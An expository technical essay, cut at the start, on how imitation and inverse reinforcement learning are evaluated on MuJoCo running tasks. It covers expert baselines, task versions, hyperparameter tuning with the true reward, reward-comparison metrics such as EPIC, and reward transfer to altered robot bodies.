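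In the MB-AIL paper, for example, reducing the policy network from 1,024 hidden units per layer to 256 lowered MB-AIL's return on Walker2d from 4170 to 705. Halving the width of the reward network, or removing one of its two layers, lowered it by at most 60 points. The paper presents this as evidence that rewards are simpler to represent than policies. But Ho and Ermon's policies had only 100 units per layer and matched the expert on the same robot, so a small network can control it well. More likely, MB-AIL needs a large network to train well, at least with the settings used. Someone using the method would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the best version's final score.

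An agent can score on Hopper by standing still, which could hide a discriminator whose output is stuck at 0.5, so HalfCheetah is better for detecting this fault. Running behavioral cloning on the same demonstrations also helps, because if an adversarial learner only matches cloning, there is no evidence from the scores that its discriminator contributed anything.

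## Can scores from different papers be compared?

Scores from two papers usually cannot be compared, even if both report normalised scores on the same task. Most papers measure scores against their own expert, and experts differ greatly. The task version, the meaning of the error bars and the way the researchers tuned each method can differ too.

### How fast is an expert?

Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a return is easy to convert into a speed. The average speed in metres per second is the return divided by 1,000, plus between 0 and 0.6 depending on the control cost.

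| Source of the expert | Expert's return | Speed, at least (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 2017 | 1,811 | 1.8 |
| Ho and Ermon, 2016 | 4,463 | 4.5 |
| IQ-Learn, 2021 | 5,098 | 5.1 |
| Jung and colleagues, 2024 | 5,455 | 5.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | about 10,600 | 10.6 |
| D4RL's reference expert, 2020 | 12,135 | 12.1 |

The slowest of these experts moves at a brisk walking pace, while Yang and colleagues' expert runs slightly faster than the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record. (Its return is converted from its D4RL score of 88.) Much of the difference probably comes from the algorithm used to train the expert and how long it ran. But Fu and colleagues used TRPO, as did Ho and Ermon, and the returns of their experts differ by a factor of 2.5.

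The speed for Fu and colleagues' expert depends on the assumption that they used the standard task, which is uncertain. Their random policy had a return of −988, while Ho and Ermon's and D4RL's both had returns of about −280, so either Fu and colleagues used a different task or they meant something else by "random".

A policy with a return of 1,811 would score 1 on Fu and colleagues' scale, 0.44 on Ho and Ermon's and 0.17 on D4RL's. Comparing raw returns doesn't solve the problem, because a return of 4,400 is almost perfect imitation of Ho and Ermon's expert but poor imitation of Yang and colleagues' expert, which runs more than twice as fast.

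A weak expert also makes it easier to reach a high normalised score without much imitation. Fu and colleagues' Ant expert had a return of only 1,538. If their task had the usual length and upright bonus, an ant that stood still would have earned about 1,000. That would be a normalised score of 0.67, compared with 0.25 on Ho and Ermon's scale. AIRL's score of 0.73 on this task with a state-only reward may therefore be little better than standing still.

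### Changes between task versions

Ho and Ermon used version 1 of the running tasks, and the current version is 5. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists the changes in between:

- Version 1 raised the limit on episode length to 1,000 steps.
- Version 2 moved the tasks to a newer Python interface for MuJoCo.
- Version 3 let users change settings such as the weight of the control cost, so the version number alone no longer fixes the reward.
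- Version 4 switched to the Python interface that MuJoCo's own developers maintain.
- Version 5 corrected several errors in the rewards and the robots.

One of the errors was in Walker2d, where the right foot had a friction value of 0.9 and the left foot had 1.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, which could change the best gait. Another error gave Hopper, Walker2d and Ant the upright bonus even for the step in which they fell, but correcting it lowers the score by at most one point per episode.

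In Ant, a change can matter more to the learner than to the score. With default settings, only version 5 subtracts a contact cost from the reward. If an ant runs identically in versions 4 and 5, this lowers its version 5 score by at most 39 points over 1,000 steps, which is less than 0.01 on Ho and Ermon's normalised scale.

The observation changes much more than the reward, from 27 numbers in version 4 to 105 in version 5, so a policy network trained on one version cannot run on the other without modification. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator also receives the 78 extra numbers. It could use them to identify the learner by how hard its feet hit the ground, even though this has almost no effect on the true return. A method could therefore do better on one version than on the other although the two rewards are nearly the same.

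### What the error bars measure

Ho and Ermon report GAIL's return on Hopper with 11 trajectories as 3615.00 ± 4.32, where 4.32 is the standard deviation over 50 episodes. The small spread shows that this policy performed consistently across episodes, but not how much the return would vary between training runs. For the three classic control problems and Reacher, they trained seven policies from different random starting points, but they mention no such repeats for the running tasks.

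On the same task, feature expectation matching, one of the older algorithms in that comparison, scored 3572.30 ± 12.03 with 11 trajectories and 3230.68 ± 4.58 with 18. The drop of 342 points is about 28 times the larger error bar. As with cloning's drop on Walker2d, the most likely cause is variation between training runs, which the error bars don't show.

A large spread between episodes can still be informative. GAIL's return on Walker2d with four trajectories was 4877.98 ± 2848.37. A walker that ran well in about seven episodes out of ten and fell early in the others would produce a similar mean and spread.

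Later papers usually repeat the training with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and report the spread between runs. This is the relevant spread for comparing methods, but some papers give it as a standard deviation and others as a standard error of the mean. With ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation, so the same results can look about three times as precise when a paper reports the standard error.

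*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) uses the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. The paper applies it first to 30 test episodes and then to ten training runs, and gives a 95% confidence interval. This limits the influence of a few extreme results but can hide failures. If eight runs scored 3,500 and two scored zero, the ordinary mean would be 2,800 and the interquartile mean 3,500.

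### Tuning with the hidden reward

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Researchers commonly try many combinations and keep the one with the highest true return, so they use the true reward to choose the settings even though the learner never receives it. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that someone with access to that reward could train a policy on it directly and would not need imitation.

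They tested whether researchers could tune without it. They trained more than 10,000 agents on the four running tasks, on Humanoid, and on four tasks for a simulated hand, such as opening a door. Each agent used one of three methods: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to DAC, or PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning), which measures the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's without training a discriminator.

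For each method and task, they trained agents with 100 random combinations of settings and five seeds. They then simulated a researcher who could afford only 25 combinations and had to pick the best by some measure other than the true return. They repeated this 100 times and checked the true return of each choice. The main alternatives were:

- **Action error:** how far the learner's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states.
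- **State divergence:** how far apart the states visited by the learner and the expert are, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.
- **Novelty:** how unfamiliar the learner's behaviour looks to a network trained on the expert's data.
- **Imitation return:** the total reward that the learner earns under its own learned reward.

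State divergence worked best for all three methods. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose both the method and its settings, the average return was close to the expert's on the running and hand tasks. The imitation return usually worked less well than even the action error. In adversarial imitation the discriminator keeps changing, so a high imitation return may only mean that the discriminator is weak.

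Tuning by the true return gave results at least as good as the expert's on almost every task, even for behavioural cloning. Hussenot and colleagues argue that scores well above the expert's are an artefact of this tuning. On the hand tasks, all three methods did much worse when the true return was unavailable for tuning. Published scores may therefore overstate how well a method would work for someone who has no reward function.

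### Reusing settings from another task

Someone whose task has no reward function could also tune on a task that has one and reuse the settings. The table shows the adversarial method's normalised scores under this approach.

| Settings tuned on | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
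| Walker2d | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.01 |

Settings tuned on Ant worked well on all four robots, but settings tuned on Hopper scored only 0.12 on Ant and 0.06 on Humanoid. This is inconvenient because Hopper is the natural choice for tuning with little compute.

Reusing settings also changes how the methods compare. When Hussenot and colleagues tuned on the test task itself, the adversarial method averaged 1.07 over the four running tasks, PWIL 1.06 and cloning 0.82. When the settings came from one of the other three tasks, the averages were 0.68, 0.85 and 0.67. The adversarial method's lead over cloning almost disappeared, and PWIL was clearly ahead of both. Leaving the demonstrations unthinned helps cloning, but they did so in both cases.

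Tuning on several tasks at once gave better results than tuning on one. Using state divergence on the task of interest worked better still, even compared with tuning on all the other tasks in the same group.

The amount of tuning can also affect what researchers conclude about parts of a method. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that their adversarial method learned nothing unless they stopped its reward from changing sharply between similar inputs. In Google's study of more than 500,000 trained agents, the choice of penalty often made little difference. Blondé and colleagues reply that ordinary penalties such as weight decay also smooth the reward, though less directly. They limit their claim to the modest hardware they used.

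### Six methods with equal tuning

Arulkumaran and Lillrank tried to remove most of these differences. In a 2023 revision of their paper, they reimplemented six imitation methods and trained them all with soft actor-critic on the same complete D4RL trajectories. For each amount of data, they made 30 attempts at tuning each method, then trained it ten times with the best settings. Cloning served as a baseline.

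Two of the six were GAIL and PWIL. A third, AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning), has no discriminator network and uses fixed rewards, positive for the expert's state-action pairs and negative for pairs from older versions of the learner. The other three were GMMIL, RED and DRIL. GMMIL compares the learner's pairs with the expert's using a fixed similarity formula. RED rewards the learner for staying where a network trained on the expert's data is accurate, and DRIL rewards it for staying where several networks trained on that data agree with each other.

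The table gives interquartile mean returns for the methods that worked.

| Trajectories | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| | GAIL | 5439 | 11239 | 3518 | 5110 |
| | PWIL | 3168 | 10776 | 3530 | 3679 |
| | AdRIL | 1192 | 37 | 3584 | 169 |
| 25 | Cloning | 4698 | 5551 | 3272 | 4956 |
| | GAIL | 5558 | 11392 | 3468 | 5056 |
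| | PWIL | 5040 | 10786 | 3418 | 3855 |
| | AdRIL | 5246 | 11244 | 3580 | 4963 |

With five trajectories, GAIL was the only method that did well on all four tasks. With 25 trajectories, AdRIL came within 6% of GAIL on every task, and behavioral cloning was close on Walker2d and Hopper. Newer methods had therefore gained little over GAIL in final return.

GMMIL, RED and DRIL had been competitive with GAIL in earlier work, but they mostly failed in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's tests. These methods originally learned only from fresh experience, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank had adapted them to reuse stored experience. They had managed to train the original forms in an early version of their code, and they suspect that the change causes the failure. The failures therefore do not show that the earlier results were wrong.

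*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* shows how much the set-up matters. Its original 2021 version used the PyBullet physics engine instead of MuJoCo, trained the methods with PPO, and took demonstrations from a weaker expert. GMMIL did best in that comparison.

Giving each method 30 tuning attempts still doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the methods had between 7 and 18 settings to tune, and 30 attempts cover 7 settings much better than 18. GAIL had many options, but researchers had already spent years finding out which ones work. The 2023 version of GAIL is also very different from the 2016 original. It reuses stored experience and handles absorbing states, and the tuning could even select AIRL's reward formula. The name "GAIL" in a results table can therefore refer to quite different programs.

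Arulkumaran and Lillrank also used the true return to tune their hyperparameters. They chose one set for all four robots, based on the robot with the lowest return, and acknowledge that it is not the best set for each robot. This choice may help explain why behavioral cloning scored only 701 on Hopper with five complete trajectories, whereas Li and colleagues nearly matched their expert with one.

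### What a paper needs to report

For its scores to be comparable with another paper's, a paper needs to state:

- the returns of the expert and the random policy, how the researchers trained the expert, and the learner's raw returns
- the task version, the simulator version and any changes to the default settings
- the number of expert state-action pairs and whether the researchers thinned them
- the number of simulator steps used in training, and whether the score comes from the final policy or the best one along the way
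- the number of training runs and test episodes, and what the error bars measure
- which settings the researchers tuned, how many combinations they tried, by what measure they chose, and whether they chose separately for each task
- whether they ran the baselines themselves or copied the scores from another paper

Copying a baseline's score from another paper is reasonable only if the experimental details match. Otherwise, researchers need to rerun the baseline on their own task and demonstrations, and tune it as carefully as the new method.

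## What can a reward that mostly pays for speed show about a learned reward?

A learner that earns the expert's return on HalfCheetah runs about as fast as the expert. Matching the expert's speed is weak evidence about the reward it learned, because many different rewards would make a robot run at that speed.

### How much of a return is speed?

HalfCheetah is the clearest case because it has no bonus for staying upright. The return is 1,000 times the average speed in metres per second, minus a control cost between 0 and 600. Ho and Ermon's expert had a return of 4,463, so speed contributed between 4,463 and 5,063 points, of which the control cost removed at most 12%. For D4RL's reference expert, which is much faster, the control cost removed at most 5%.

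Speed also explains nearly all of the normalised score. Torques drawn uniformly at random incur a control cost of about 200 points per episode. Ho and Ermon's random policy had a return of −282, so if it drew its torques this way, it drifted backwards at about 0.08 metres per second. The expert's return was 4,746 points higher, and the difference in control cost can account for at most 400 of those points, or 8%.

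Ant is a partial exception, because its control cost can reach 4 per step and the robot has to economise on effort.

### Why the reward is easy to learn

Forward velocity is one of the 17 numbers in HalfCheetah's observation, and the true reward is nearly equal to it. A learned reward that copied only this number would be wrong by at most 0.6 from omitting the control cost on the torques, plus a little because the speed changes during a step. This may be why shrinking the reward network did so little harm in the MB-AIL experiments.

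*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write learned rewards as short programs that a reader can check. Its program for Hopper gives its largest weight, 3 per unit, to positive values of input 5. In Gym's ordering this input is the forward velocity, but the program's inputs are probably rescaled or in another order, because its comments describe input 0, the torso's height in Gym, as usually negative. The program also contains a mistake. Its comments describe a "strong bonus" for negative values of inputs 0 and 1, but the code subtracts reward for them. A researcher who looked only at the return could easily miss this mistake.

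A learned reward can also easily correlate with a reward this simple. The Pearson correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship. Suppose the sampled speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second. A learned reward that is 1 above 5 metres per second and 0 below has a correlation of 0.87 with speed, even though it doesn't reward the robot for going faster once it is above 5.

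### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour does not determine its reward. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return and leaves their order unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious family of changes in 1999, called potential-based shaping:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an episode, the potential added at the end of one step cancels the potential subtracted at the start of the next. In a long episode, almost all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which the policy can't influence, so the best policy is the same under r and r′. Fu and colleagues explain that only additions of this form are safe for a researcher who knows nothing about the dynamics.

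Potential-based shaping can change individual rewards a great deal without changing the best policy. Suppose the true reward is speed, γ is 0.99 and the potential is 10 times the speed. A cheetah running steadily at 4.5 metres per second receives 4.5 per step under the true reward and 4.05 under the shaped one. A cheetah that speeds up from 4.0 to 4.3 metres per second during a step receives 4.15 under the true reward and 6.72 under the shaped one, so the two rewards rank these steps in opposite orders.

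Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and shaping with a bounded potential. The bound matters for the running tasks because, without discounting, the forward reward is itself a shaping term whose potential is the robot's horizontal position divided by Δt. Allowing unbounded potentials would therefore make the forward reward equivalent to zero reward.

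GAIL has a more basic problem. If training succeeds perfectly, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything the expert does, and its output could be anything in states that neither the expert nor the learner visits. Real training stops short of this point, but the discriminator then reflects only how the last learner still differed from the expert.

### Three rewards for a cheetah at 4.5 metres per second

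Suppose the expert runs at 4.5 metres per second, and ignore the control cost. Consider three rewards that an inverse reinforcement learning method might output:

- **Speed:** the robot earns its speed, v.
- **Target speed:** the robot earns −|v − 4.5|, so it does best at exactly 4.5.
- **Expert-like states:** the robot earns 1 when its pose and velocities match a moment of the expert's stride, and 0 otherwise.

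The table shows what each would pay per step.

| Behaviour | Speed | Target speed | Expert-like states | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Running like the expert | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Sliding on its back at 4.5 m/s | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Running at 12 m/s | 12 | −7.5 | 0 | 12,000 |

If the reinforcement learning algorithm can't find a policy that moves faster than 4.5 metres per second, a policy trained on any of these rewards will have a true return of about 4,500 and a normalised score of 1. The cheetah trained on target speed might be sliding on its back and would still get the same score as one running upright.

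With a stronger algorithm, the policy trained on speed would reach 12 metres per second and a normalised score of about 2.6, while the other two policies would stay at a score of 1.

Changing the task also distinguishes these rewards. On a slope too steep for the cheetah to exceed 3 metres per second, rewards for speed and for target speed would both still make it climb as fast as it could. The reward for expert-like states would be zero, because no reachable state matches the expert's. Changing the robot's body can have a similar effect.

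### When the expert is far from optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is optimal, or nearly so, under the reward being inferred. Ho and Ermon's HalfCheetah expert did not meet this assumption, since later experts run more than twice as fast on the same task.

If the expert is assumed to be optimal, a demonstration at 4.5 metres per second is evidence against the speed reward, since an optimal cheetah with that reward would run faster. The correct inference would be a reward for matching a target speed or for reaching states like the expert's. Some methods allow for randomness in the expert's actions, but randomness alone does not explain an expert that has settled on a slow gait.

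This makes a normalised score of 1 hard to interpret. If the expert is slow and a strong algorithm trained on the learned reward only matches the expert, the learned reward is probably not speed. If the expert is close to the maximum possible speed, all three rewards lead to about the same return again.

### Correlation with the true reward

The most direct check is to compute the learned and true rewards for the same steps and correlate them, but the result depends on which steps the researcher samples. The target-speed reward has a correlation of 1 with speed if the sampled speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 4.5 metres per second, and 0 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 9. A sample drawn from the learner and a slow expert contains few speeds above the expert's, so it can't distinguish the target-speed reward from a reward for speed. The correlation of 0.99 that Garg and colleagues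 found for IQ-Learn on Hopper is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Shaping can cause the opposite error by giving two equivalent rewards a low correlation. In the earlier example, where the potential is 10 times the speed, suppose the speeds at the start and end of a step have a correlation of 0.9. The shaped reward then has a correlation of only 0.19 with the true reward.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations for nine methods on six tasks: three mazes, a kitchen with a robot arm, turning a pen with a simulated hand, and pushing a T-shaped block. The paper's own method had the highest average Pearson correlation, 0.77. AIRL averaged 0.66 and IQ-Learn 0.53, with a low of 0.34 in the kitchen. Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the rewards, were higher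 for the same three methods, at 0.85, 0.74 and 0.64 respectively.

IQ-Learn scored 0.99 on Hopper but only 0.53 on these tasks, which fits the idea that a running reward is unusually easy to match. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different implementations and data. Chen and colleagues did not test the running tasks.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses running tasks and reports a correlation of 0.92 between estimated and true mean return. Returns are easier to match than individual rewards, because errors on separate steps can cancel.

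An average over all samples can also hide errors at high rewards, where a strong optimiser will end up. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards used to train language models, therefore also reports how closely the learned and true rewards agree on the best 10% of responses. For a cheetah, the equivalent check would use the fastest tenth of the sampled steps, provided the sample includes steps faster than the expert's.

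### Retraining from scratch

A researcher can also freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it and measure that policy's true return.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran the test on the four running tasks in *f-IRL*. Their method raises the reward on trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, retrains the policy and repeats. They compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), an older approach that looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. Each method learned from one expert trajectory. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's, with f-IRL's averaged over its three variants.

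| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| | trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL | trained with the reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| | trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The new policies did about as well as the original ones, and better on Ant, so the rewards are usable without the learner they were trained with. AIRL's reward produced a ratio of −0.03 on HalfCheetah, but AIRL's own policy had reached only 0.19, so the failure began before retraining.

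These results don't show which reward the methods found. Ni and colleagues trained the HalfCheetah expert, which had a return of 12,427, until it stopped improving, and they later used the same algorithm for retraining. Policies rewarded for speed, for matching a target of 12.4 metres per second, or for reaching expert-like states could all have scored close to 1.

Gleave and colleagues describe two ways in which retraining can mislead. A correct reward fails the test if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise it, and a wrong reward passes if it agrees with the true one about the best outcome. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A robot trained on that reward goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice.

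Some recent papers draw conclusions about learned rewards without retraining a policy on them. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the normalised return of the policy trained along with the reward on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and calls the result "higher reward quality". *BiCQL-ML* measures episode returns to try to show that it learns reward functions effectively. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* lists "reward recovery and policy imitation" as a single item to evaluate, though it also tests whether its reward transfers to new dynamics. Chen and colleagues did retrain in the mazes and the kitchen, and reported the correlations separately.

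### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare rewards directly, without training a policy. It has two steps:

1. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If R contains a potential, the added terms cancel it.
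2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task from the AIRL paper in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. AIRL learned from 100,000 steps of demonstrations. Two other methods learned from labels based on the true reward, either for single steps (regression) or for pairs of short trajectories (preferences). The table gives distances, measured over steps sampled from a random policy, and true returns (higher is better).

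| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original policy | Return, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.04 | – | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | – | −30.4 |

AIRL succeeded by the standard test, because its own policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the rewards it learned did very badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable only on the steps that AIRL's own policy took, and misled new policies that took other steps. The EPIC distances correctly predicted this failure. This is the clearest evidence here that a good imitation score can accompany a useless reward, although it comes from a maze and one implementation of AIRL.

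Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make their own test fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one point on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so the distance between the two rewards is small when measured on steps from either policy. It rises to 0.40 on steps from a mixture of the two.

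"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions", which introduced the EPIC distance between rewards, compared only hand-written rewards on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Hopper, the EPIC distance between the running and backflipping rewards was about 0.71, the value EPIC gives to unrelated rewards. A simpler measure, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel.

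EPIC would fail on the three-reward example for the same reason it fails on Mirage. Gleave and colleagues sampled steps in HalfCheetah from a random policy, which hardly moves the cheetah. Below 4.5 metres per second, the speed and target-speed rewards differ only by a constant, so EPIC would give them a distance of 0. To distinguish them, the sample would need steps from a policy faster than the expert. This is easy on a benchmark, because the researcher has the true reward and can use it to train such a policy.

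Later work has found further problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps outside its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. EPIC's initial adjustment pairs states at random, so a cheetah could jump from one pose to another in a single step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers samples that contain few of the possible steps.

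There is also a question of what a small distance guarantees. Gleave and colleagues prove, for problems with finitely many states, that a policy optimised for the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

of discounted return, where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is at least 1 and grows as the sample covers the policies' steps less well. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns about ‖R‖ per step collects about 100‖R‖ in total. Even with K = 1, the bound rules out losing all of this only if D is below 0.0625, which requires a correlation above 0.992. *STARC* (2023), which proposes a replacement, proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

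### Learning from poor demonstrations

If a method had worked out that the expert wanted to go fast, it should be able to outrun a slow expert. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried this with a method called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). It uses demonstrations of varying quality, ranked from worst to best, and works as follows:

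1. Pick two demonstrations and cut a 50-step piece from each.
2. Add up the learned rewards over each piece. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the piece with the higher total comes from the better demonstration is e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73.
3. Adjust the reward so that it gives more probability to the correct ranking, and repeat with other pairs.
4. Train a new policy on the finished reward.

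Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a policy at different points in its training on the true reward, ranked them by true return, and grouped them into overlapping stages. In HalfCheetah, for example, stage 1 held the worst 9 trajectories and stage 3 held the worst 24. The table gives the distance travelled, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a policy trained on the true reward.

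| Task | Stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| | 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | |
| | 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | |
| Hopper | 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| | 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | |
| | 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | |
| Ant | 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| | 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | |

T-REX beat the best demonstration at every stage of HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Ant, it beat a demonstration that barely moved, but travelled only 7.3 metres when trained on one that covered 54.6. Its learned reward also correlated less well with the true reward on Ant.

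Brown and colleagues conclude that T-REX can infer what a demonstrator was trying to do, even when the demonstrator did it badly. Their videos support a narrower reading for stage 1 of HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration was a crawl and T-REX learned a similar crawl at almost four times the speed. The network had to learn a reward that increased with the demonstrations' rank, and it could do so by rewarding forward velocity, which was one of its inputs. Because the intent in this task is also to move faster, the experiment can't show whether T-REX inferred that intent or only extrapolated the trend in speed.

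Suppose the demonstrator's goal is to run at 3 metres per second, rather than as fast as possible, and its best attempt reaches only 2. Ranking the attempts by how close they come to 3 gives the same order as ranking them by speed, so T-REX could not infer from this ranking that the reward should stop increasing at 3.

Outrunning the demonstrator is weak evidence that a method has learned the demonstrator's intent. GAIL, which is designed only to imitate, travelled further than the best demonstration at all three stages of Hopper. Its always-positive reward probably kept the hopper upright for longer. In the Atari game Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 points after training on demonstrations that scored at most 800, but its learned reward matched the game's reward poorly. The policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed.

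On the running tasks, Brown and colleagues also added the true control penalty to the learned reward, so T-REX did not have to infer the one term that competes with speed. The penalty alone did not make the robots run. T-REX did not need a precise ranking, however. It still beat the best demonstration at every stage of HalfCheetah and Hopper when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by when they occurred in training instead of by return.

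### Goals that the running tasks leave out

The aims in HalfCheetah's true reward hardly conflict. Using full torque instead of half torque adds 0.45 to the control penalty per step, so it is worthwhile whenever it adds at least 0.45 metres per second. A policy trained on a learned reward that omitted the control penalty would lose at most a few hundred points out of 12,000. Tasks whose aims do conflict can be much harder. T-REX scored zero on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two Atari games that Brown and colleagues say require the player to navigate a maze and balance several objectives.

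Constraints and rare events are also missing, apart from falls. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds them by changing the reward. Whenever Hopper leans by more than 0.1 radians, it has a one in ten chance of losing 50 points. Walker2d has the same chance of losing 30 points when it leans by more than 0.5 radians. For Hopper, the penalty averages 5 points per leaning step, more than the 3.6 that Ho and Ermon's expert earned per step. An expert that maximised its average return would therefore avoid leaning just as it would if the penalty were always exactly 5 points. Its demonstrations would show that leaning is bad, but not that the penalty is rare and severe. The paper's method learns a distribution of rewards instead of a single value, and it learned cautious behaviour better than methods that match only the average.

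The learner also can't infer a goal that depends on something missing from its observations. The default observation omits horizontal position, so no reward computed from that observation could express "stop after 100 metres".

These limits come from the choice of reward and observation, since the same robots can do more than run. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people taught HalfCheetah to stand up and sit, and taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 comparisons in 34 minutes. Gleave and colleagues used a hand-written backflip reward for Hopper in their comparison. Researchers could train an expert on that reward, hide the reward from the learner and score the result in the usual way.

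## Do the learned rewards still work when the robot's body is changed?

In the best-known test, an ant with two disabled legs learned to crawl forward using a reward that AIRL had inferred from a healthy ant, but it scored only 41% as high as an ant trained on the true reward. Later papers report better scores, but missing comparisons make it hard to tell how much better their learned rewards are.

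To test transfer, researchers learn a reward on the normal robot, then change its body and train a new policy from scratch with that reward. The change has to be large enough that the old gait fails. A reward for moving forward should still work, but a reward for copying the expert's exact movements will mislead the new policy.

Two comparisons help to interpret the score. Running the old policy on the new body without further training shows whether the old gait fails there. Training a policy on the new body with the true reward shows roughly how high a score is possible.

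### How a reward can depend on the body

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a world with three states, S, A and B. The learner starts in S, where action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B, so the best policy always takes action a.

A second reward, which pays +1 for taking a in S and −1 for taking b, leads to the same best policy, so demonstrations can't rule it out. But this reward depends on the old dynamics. If a change in the world swaps the effects of the two actions, so that a leads to B, a policy trained on this reward will still take a and will visit B every time.

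A learned reward can stop working when the robot's body is changed. For example, a reward for the torques that made a simulated ant with normal legs run is no use when those torques act on a shrunken leg.

### What AIRL's theory promises

AIRL tries to avoid this by writing f(s, a, s′) as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and moving only g to the new body. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, g equals the true reward up to a constant. The argument runs as follows:

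1. At the end of perfect training, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, this is the advantage of the action, meaning how much more the expert can earn by taking it than the state is worth on average.
2. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, and each action leads to exactly one next state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state.
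3. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting the terms for each state gives g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).
4. The left side doesn't depend on s′. V − h must therefore be the same in every state that can follow s.
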